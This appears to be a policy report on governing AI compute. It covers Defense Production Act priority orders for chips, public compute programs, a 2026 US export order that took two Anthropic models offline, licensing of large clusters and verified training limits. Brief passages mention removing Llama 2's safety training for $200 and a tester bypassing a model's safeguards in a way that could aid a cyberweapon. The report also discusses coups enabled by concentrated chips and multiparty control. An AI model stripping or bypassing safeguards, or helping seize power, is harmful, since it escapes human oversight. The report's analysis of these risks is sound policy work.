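Nvidia could give Dell chips already due to arrive from Taiwan, and its other customers would wait slightly longer. But an order for 2 million chips would take about 80 days of output and cause serious delays. Filling it without delaying other buyers would require more production in Taiwan and South Korea, which the United States cannot compel. Its export controls can only stop a foreign factory from shipping chips.

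The government could avoid the problem by renting computing capacity, because the act also covers services. A rated order for cloud computing could make Microsoft or Google serve the government before other customers, using chips already installed in the United States. Renting 250,000 H100-equivalents would take less than 2% of what the five hyperscalers owned at the end of 2025. The government also wouldn't need to find a building and electricity for new chips.

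The government has to pay in either case. The original act gave the president power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. At the costs given earlier, 100,000 Blackwell chips and a data center to hold them would cost about $9 billion.

### The power to allocate

The act's stronger power lets the government decide how a company uses its materials, services or facilities. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014), officials can order a company to reserve capacity for future rated orders, tell it to take or avoid a particular action, or limit how much of a material goes to a particular use. For AI chips, that could mean reserving a tenth of Nvidia's output for defense work or capping the number it sells to social media companies.

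The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the president must make two findings before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The first is that the material is "scarce and critical," and the second is that the country cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without seriously disrupting that market. AI chips probably meet the first condition in 2026. The second is harder to meet, because the government can get 100,000 chips with an ordinary rated order and delay other buyers by only a few days.

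The government used this power to put domestic buyers first in April 2020, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency restricted exports of respirators, surgical masks and gloves. The Trump administration also pressed 3M to stop sending respirators to Canada and Latin America. 3M warned that other countries might retaliate, and Canadian officials pointed out that Canada supplied materials and medical workers to the United States. Within days the administration agreed that 3M could keep exporting to Canada and Latin America, and 3M promised to import 166.5 million respirators, mostly from China. The United States would be in a weaker position with AI chips, because it depends on other countries for most of their production.

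### Is the act in force, and has the government used it for AI?

A stopgap spending law moved the act's expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The president signed the spending law on September 2 (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*). The act has lapsed before, in October and November 2025 and for ten months in 1990 and 1991. During the 1990–1991 lapse, which overlapped with the Gulf War, the government used older laws to give military orders priority. Another lapse would therefore matter more for civilian uses than for the Pentagon.

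A House bill would extend the act to 2031 but limit its use. The president could issue rated orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The bill would also limit control of any material's civilian distribution to one year, plus up to 180 days if the president told Congress it was essential (House of Representatives, 2026). The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but it had no Senate counterpart by August.

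The government does not appear to have used the act to get AI chips ahead of other buyers, though some routine Pentagon computer orders may carry DO ratings. In 2023 President Biden used the act's information-gathering powers to make AI developers report very large training runs and computing clusters, an order Trump revoked in January 2025. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply its models without the company's limits on military use. A rated order for chips would be closer to the act's usual purpose than a demand to change those terms of use.

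Colin Grabow of the Cato Institute, which favors free markets, argues that the Defense Production Act has become a general tool for presidents to intervene in the economy (Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*). Its uses in 2026 support this. Trump used it in June to replenish weapons after the war with Iran (The National (2026), *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies*) and in October to offer oil refineries up to $150 million (Department of Energy (2026), *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*). A president willing to use the act this broadly could easily extend it to AI.

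### Steel in 1943, vaccines in 2021

**The Controlled Materials Plan.** In 1942 the US government tried to run war production mainly with priority ratings. Military agencies signed more than $100 billion of contracts in the first half of the year and gave so many of them top ratings that the ratings meant little. A factory with a high rating could still lack the steel to finish a ship.

The War Production Board replaced this system in 1943 with quotas for steel, copper and aluminum. Every quarter, the Army, Navy and other agencies listed how much of each metal their programs needed. The board compared the total with expected supply and cut the programs to fit. Each agency divided its quota among its main contractors, which passed shares on to their subcontractors. A mill could then check that a quota covered each order.

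The plan worked well enough that the government revived it for the Korean War. It matched orders to the metal available and ended much of the competition for priority ratings, although new mills also eased the shortages in 1943. AI chips would suit such a plan in one respect, because a few scarce parts limit production. But the board could control the mills because they were American, and most of the factories that make AI chips and their parts are not.

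**Vaccine supplies.** In 2020 and 2021 the US government put priority ratings on contracts for COVID-19 vaccines. Vaccine makers passed the ratings to American suppliers of filters, plastic bioreactor bags and other equipment, and those suppliers had to fill the rated orders first. Foreign vaccine makers had to wait, even though there was no formal export ban. In April 2021 Adar Poonawalla, who runs the Serum Institute of India, publicly asked Biden to lift what he called an embargo on raw materials. He said shortages were affecting his company's production of the Novavax vaccine.

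In June 2021 the White House removed the priority ratings for AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi, whose vaccines the United States was not yet using, so that suppliers could choose which customers to serve. The ratings helped American production, but it is hard to tell how much of the foreign shortage they caused, because demand for the same supplies had surged worldwide. Large rated orders for AI chips would similarly delay orders from foreign buyers and from American companies without a rating.

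### Europe's crisis orders

The European Chips Act of 2023 contains a similar power, but only for emergencies. The Council, which represents EU governments, first has to declare a semiconductor crisis. The European Commission can then require certain chip factories to prioritize orders, at a fair price, for critical sectors such as health, energy and defense. A factory that refuses can face daily fines.

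The power covers factories that have a special status under the act, and other companies that accepted the obligation in return for public money. One factory with this status is TSMC's joint venture in Dresden, which is due to start production in 2027. It will make chips for cars and industry on processes no finer than 12 nm, which are several generations too old for leading AI processors. Europe could therefore use an order to keep its car plants running, but not to get Blackwell chips. The Commission planned to revise the act in 2026, but stronger powers would not help with AI chips until Europe has factories that can make them.

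### Publicly owned and subsidized computing

Governments have mostly bought computing power for researchers and small companies. The table compares their projects with Colossus 2, which has about 1.15 million H100-equivalents:

| Project | H100-equivalents | Share of Colossus 2 | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solstice, planned at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois | 250,000 | 22% | Government scientists and industry partners |
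| One planned EU AI gigafactory | 250,000 | 22% | Public users in proportion to public funding; paying customers for the rest |
| India's subsidized pool | About 38,000 | 3% | Approved startups, researchers, students and public bodies |
| JUPITER, in Germany | 24,000 | 2% | Mainly researchers chosen by expert review |

The figures are based on the assumptions that Solstice and the gigafactory each have 100,000 Blackwell chips and that India's accelerators are on average as fast as H100s. India's accelerators are spread across several cloud companies, so they could not be used together for one large training run.

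**United States.** The National AI Research Resource, a pilot program that began in 2024, gives American researchers and teachers free use of government supercomputers and donated cloud services. Reviewers choose among their proposals. An official task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on a full version. At $44 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for 59 megawatts, about 6% of Amazon's New Carlisle campus, with nothing left for running costs. The Energy Department's planned Solstice supercomputer would be much larger, but the department is relying on Nvidia and Oracle to help build it, so scientists will have to share it.

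The EU planned to pay up to 17% of a gigafactory's computing costs, with the host countries paying at least as much. If each paid 17%, public users would get about a third of its capacity, or 85,000 H100-equivalents. That would be a big improvement for European universities, but it equals only 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

**India.** The government pays up to 40% of the cost of computing time, which brought the average price down to about 65 rupees an hour per chip in 2025, less than a dollar. It also chooses some developers for much larger awards. In 2025 it gave the startup Sarvam the use of 4,096 H100s for six months. At 40% of their rated speed, they could perform:

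4,096 × 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 15.8 million seconds ≈ 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

That is more than twice the estimated training compute of GPT-4. A public program can therefore support a serious national developer with far fewer chips than a frontier cluster has, if it concentrates them on one or two projects. Dividing the same chips among hundreds of users helps more people but rules out large training runs.

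Annual budgets make it hard for governments to offer the long commitments that chip suppliers favor. The stopgap law that extended the Defense Production Act also stops agencies from starting projects that were not funded in fiscal 2026. The act has a fund for expanding production, but the fund can carry over only $750 million from one year to the next, enough for the hardware of about 12,500 Blackwell chips. The Pentagon has requested $30.4 billion for work under the act in fiscal 2027, including large amounts for chemicals, minerals and munitions.

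### A reserve of computing power

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in November 2025 that the US government build a national reserve of computing power for its own use, while denying that OpenAI wanted government guarantees for its data centers. OpenAI could still benefit from a reserve, since the government might pay to run OpenAI's models on it.

A government that stockpiled chips the way it stockpiles oil would waste most of their value. If hardware loses its value evenly over five years, 100,000 Blackwell chips costing about $6 billion would lose $1.2 billion a year in a warehouse. A useful reserve would have to run all the time, perhaps on research that the government could interrupt in an emergency.

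The government could instead pay for the right to take over private capacity when needed. Similarly, under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, airlines promise planes to the military for emergencies and get access to government business in peacetime. A cloud company could promise a share of its chips on similar terms. Those chips would already be running, so the government would not have to compete for new ones during a shortage. The Defense Production Act's provision for voluntary agreements with industry might help, and it is one of the few parts of the act that will not expire on December 11, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*.

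## Who should control concentrated compute, and under what limits?

Governments can control AI through chips more easily than through software, data or people, but whoever controls the chips can also abuse that power. In June 2026 the US government used export law to cut off all users' access to two of Anthropic's models for more than two weeks, without publishing a standard or holding a hearing. Of the main proposals for governing compute, a licensing law for the largest clusters is the easiest to enforce. An agreement between the United States and China to limit training would achieve more but be much harder to verify.

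### What makes chips governable

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons why compute is the easiest input to AI to regulate:

- **Detectability:** large training runs need thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity.
- **Excludability:** a seller can refuse to hand over a chip, but nobody can take back a published algorithm.
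- **Quantifiability:** inspectors can count chips and look up their speed.
- **Concentrated supply:** one or a few companies dominate several steps of production.

These properties let a government see who is training large models, influence who gets chips and punish developers that break the rules. It could do this without regulating phones or laptops, since only about one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 was an AI data center chip.

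Controlling chips gives much less control over a model once it exists, because running a copy takes far fewer chips than training it. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2, an open-weight model, with one GPU and $200. Some specialised models also take little compute to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10<sup>23</sup> operations, about a thousandth of a leading 2025 training run. A dangerous biology model of that size would fall outside any rule aimed at large clusters.

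### Oil, uranium and aging chips

Whole economies need oil and compute, and few countries supply either. When Arab producers cut oil exports in 1973, the world price roughly quadrupled within months. A chip embargo would work more slowly, because a country cut off from new chips can keep using the ones it has.

Countries that host data centers also have less bargaining power than oil states. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) points out that oil companies had to go where the oil was and pay for it, while AI companies present themselves as bringing the resource to the host. The host mostly offers land and electricity, which the company could find elsewhere.

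*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares advanced chips to enriched uranium and argues that governments should track them just as closely. Sastry and colleagues find that the comparison holds in part. Uranium enrichment and AI training are both expensive, and both can produce something useful or dangerous. The chip supply chain is even narrower than the nuclear one. Each dual-use item that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in chipmaking have only one. But chips are not radioactive, so radiation detectors at borders cannot find them. Stolen model weights are also a finished product, unlike a stolen bomb design, which still requires uranium.

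Chips also lose value much faster than uranium, which stays usable for longer than any government will last. The performance a dollar buys has risen about 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. If a chip were worth only what it would cost to buy the same speed new, its value after three years would be:

1 ÷ 1.49<sup>3</sup> ≈ 30% of the original price

A shortage can reverse this decline for a while. Companies could not get enough newer chips, so the hourly rent for an H100 rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to September 7, 2026, four years after the chip's launch (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). By the end of November, rents were falling and some sellers had servers they could not sell (The Information, *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*).

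Lasting power over compute comes from controlling the supply of new chips, because a stockpile protects its owner for only a few years. But a supplier loses its influence if buyers can get equally good chips elsewhere.

### Governments and AI companies

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The department lifted the restrictions on June 30 (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

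The department used an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a company to get a license, without public notice or comment. It had used such letters before to block chip sales to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis for using one here uncertain. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied to foreigners of every nationality. Export law does cover the release of technology to foreigners, but a person who asks Fable a question receives only an answer, not the model's weights. The department could argue that foreign developers can use many such answers to train a similar model. However, BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology did not count as a release.

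The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks said a trusted partner had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that could help someone operate a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about. It also said the letter did not specify the security concern, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Outsiders therefore had no official standard for judging either account.

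Other companies had reason to take the order as a warning. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Two people told CNBC that officials then began deciding which companies could use new frontier models, though a White House official denied that the government approves releases (ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)).

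All this happened under an executive order that described its testing program as voluntary. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order directs security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. By October the administration had still not published the resulting framework. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

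The June order concerned models, but the government has similar power through chips. For example, American companies need its permission to put chips in the Gulf. *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026) reports that the November 2026 rule also gives the Commerce Secretary wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards. A company waiting for several such decisions may agree to an unrelated request instead of going to court. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other.

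Anthropic and several of the government's critics would still let officials block a dangerous model. Anthropic wants a transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a power for Congress to overturn the decision. The James Madison Institute prefers voluntary testing, because it expects any regulatory choke point to become a political tool. But in June 2026 a choke point formed without a licensing law, and because there was no such law, officials were free to act without published limits.

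### Companies and the public

A few companies, chiefly Nvidia and the hyperscalers, decide who else can train a large model. Smaller developers often rely on a large cloud company, as Mistral does on Microsoft and Cohere on Oracle, according to *Lifespan of AI Chips* on Princeton University's CITP Blog. This gives them access to chips, but their supplier may also be a competitor.

Secondhand chips are unlikely to help newcomers much. CITP Blog's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) points out that a buyer of used chips still needs power, cooling, networking and expertise, so most potential buyers already own large numbers of chips.

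Rules that put domestic buyers first could further strengthen the largest companies. The GAIN AI Act would let a chipmaker sell every chip it withheld from China to one hyperscaler, and the November rule already favors American cloud companies over local ones in Malaysia. Congress could limit this effect by reserving some chips for smaller buyers, or by requiring large cloud companies to serve customers on published terms, as phone companies must.

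Competition already provides some protection. Cloud companies rent chips to rival developers because it is profitable, and in 2024 Sastry and colleagues saw no sign that compute providers were using their power for political ends. That could change if the number of providers fell or if one developer's AI became so valuable that its owner preferred to keep all the chips.

### Countries that depend on others

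Foreign customers had no say in the June order, although it targeted them. *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* (Kohli, 2026) argues that countries such as India need their own AI because businesses around the world lost access overnight to a model they relied on. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says the order angered Europeans and hurt the people who defend computer systems against attack. Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, replies in *The Anthropic episode* that the order was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. Even if he is right, an accidental shutdown can do as much damage as a deliberate one.

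A country that owned its own chips would still have lost Fable, because Anthropic controls access to the model. Its protection depends on which part of the supply fails:

| What the country has | If it loses access to American models | If it cannot buy new American chips |
|---|---|---|
| Only subscriptions to American models | The service stops | The service can continue |
| Its own data center and an open-weight model | It can keep using a somewhat weaker model | It can keep running but falls behind |
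| Its own data center and a strong national developer | It can keep using and improving its own model | It can keep running but struggles to train larger models |

A country's cheapest protection against losing access to AI models is to run an open-weight model on domestic servers. Most of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies. These companies cannot switch off a copy already downloaded, but the country would depend on them for better versions. Most countries also lack the bargaining power that the Netherlands and South Korea get from their chip industries.

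### Is it safer to have fewer actors?

A few developers can coordinate more easily than many. Five developers form ten pairs that need to trust each other, while fifty form 1,225. The five with the most compute are all American, so Congress could bind all of them with one law. If one developer found a new training method dangerous, the others could agree to stop using it without worrying about dozens of smaller competitors.

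Having only a few companies or agencies control the chips also makes it easier for someone to seize power. Coup leaders have usually needed soldiers and officials, who could stop the coup by refusing to obey. The 1991 coup in the Soviet Union failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would mainly need the cooperation of whoever controlled the chips. That might take dozens of people if many independent companies owned the chips, but only a few if one company or agency did. Sastry and colleagues also warn that centralised power has often led to bad economic decisions and the suppression of dissent.

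A country could get much of the benefit of coordination without giving one person control, because coordination is easier when there are few sites to inspect, and the danger of a coup depends on how many people must agree before anyone can use the chips. Sastry and colleagues discuss "multiparty control," in which several parties share control over risky training runs. For example, a very large job might start only after the owner, a regulator and an independent body had each approved it with their own digital key.

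Such a system would be hard to build securely, and any key holder could block legitimate work. To prevent a coup, it would have to cover running models as well as training them, because a leader could use existing models. Legal limits and independent owners will therefore remain important.

### Licensing large clusters

A licensing law would forbid anyone to operate a cluster above a certain size without permission. To get a license, the operator might have to protect model weights, identify its largest customers and report major training runs. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, used a reporting threshold of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second in a single data center:

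10<sup>20</sup> ÷ (1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 50,500 H100s

Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 44 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, enough for fewer than 900 sites of this size. The actual number of such sites is lower because many chips are in smaller ones. A regulator could inspect every site above the threshold in its own country, while startups and universities would fall far below it.

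The strongest objection to licensing is that it would formalise the power the government used in June 2026 and help large companies keep out competitors. Supporters can reply that published criteria, deadlines and court appeals would give officials less freedom than they have now. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can set limits on frontier development that outsiders can verify and audit. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) believe that US export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, but that the United States can regulate AI at home without stifling competition.

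Concentration makes licensing easier to enforce because there are few sites. It also helps companies influence the regulator, which would depend on them for much of its information. Sastry and colleagues recommend internal inspectors, public reports, protection for whistleblowers, and a review of the thresholds at least once a year.

### Guaranteed access

A government could require large cloud companies to reserve some computing power for researchers or allied countries. One percent of the computing power the five hyperscalers owned at the end of 2025 would be about 140,000 H100-equivalents, almost six times the capacity of Germany's JUPITER supercomputer. Researchers could use the reserved share to check companies' safety claims without asking those companies for chips.

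For allies, the guarantee could be a treaty that promised a share of new chips or continued access to American models. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) say in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the administration should use its AI exports program for economic statecraft, instead of approving deals that companies would make anyway. Giving allies reliable access would be one way to do that.

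A supplier may break its promise to provide chips when they are scarcest, which is when the buyer most needs them. Buyers of nuclear fuel have the same worry, so the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries that lose their normal supply. A similar reserve of unused chips would quickly go out of date. An ally would do better to have working data centers on its own territory and the right to run American models there. It could also make its own exports of equipment or materials depend on continued access.

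A guarantee is easier to deliver when compute is concentrated, because the government would have to bind only a few companies. But other countries would find it harder to trust, because a country that lost its American supply could not buy as many good chips anywhere else.

### Shared international facilities

Several countries could build a frontier cluster together, as European countries built the physics laboratory CERN. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies. Members would share the costs and the results, and no country would have to build its own complete AI industry.

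A shared AI site would cost its members much more than CERN, which spends roughly $1.5 billion a year. A one-gigawatt site costs about $44 billion, and replacing its computing hardware every five years would add $6 billion a year. The members would also have to keep expanding the site to stay at the frontier.

A shared facility could also make concentration worse. If it replaced competing private projects, whoever took control of it would have the world's strongest AI and no close rival. Sastry and colleagues add that the economy would suffer if few outsiders could build on the facility's models. The members could reduce the danger by dividing the facility among several countries, requiring joint approval for large jobs and letting private developers continue, though joint approval would slow the project.

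The concentration of compute makes a shared frontier facility harder to start. The United States and its companies have most of the chips, so they have the least reason to share control, and their partners could not easily build an equal facility without them. A smaller shared facility for testing models and studying safety would be more realistic because it would not need to match the largest private clusters.

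### Verified limits on training

States could agree not to train models above a certain size. They would declare their large clusters, register their chips and let inspectors check both. Satellites can help find a large site, such as Huawei's campus at Horinger, but cannot count its chips accurately, so inspectors would have to go inside. They would also need to verify how operators used the chips without learning trade secrets. Nuclear experts have developed "information barriers" that confirm facts about a warhead while hiding its design, and researchers hope to build similar tools for AI chips.

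Hidden chips are the strongest objection. Suppose the agreement banned training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. At 40% of their rated speed, the number of H100s needed to reach that in 90 days would be:

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds) ≈ 16,000

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought about 40 times that many H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Better algorithms would make cheating even easier. If training efficiency kept tripling every year, a developer could train an equally strong model three years later with a twenty-seventh of the chips, or about 600 H100s, which would need less than one megawatt of power.

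Larger runs are much harder to hide. A run of 10<sup>28</sup> operations in 90 days would need about 1.6 million H100s and more than two gigawatts. Faster chips would reduce the number needed, but the site would still be very large. An agreement could therefore limit the biggest training runs for some years, but it could not permanently prevent developers from achieving a particular ability. Sastry and colleagues suggest using the time gained to build defenses before the ability spreads.

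The agreement would also need a penalty for cheating. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests backing the agreement with control over chip exports, so that a country that refused inspections could lose its supply of chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a similar proposal, Chips for Peace, which would restrict hardware to prevent the spread of dangerous AI.

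Concentration makes an agreement easier to negotiate because the United States and China have most of the world's AI compute. But their shares are so unequal that they may not agree on a limit. An equal cap on total compute would require the United States to give up a roughly ninefold lead, while a freeze at current levels would require China to accept that lead permanently. Both might more easily accept a common limit on the size of a single training run, since neither would have to give up chips. The threat to cut off China's chip supplies would be most useful before China can make enough good chips for itself, which is unlikely before about 2030.
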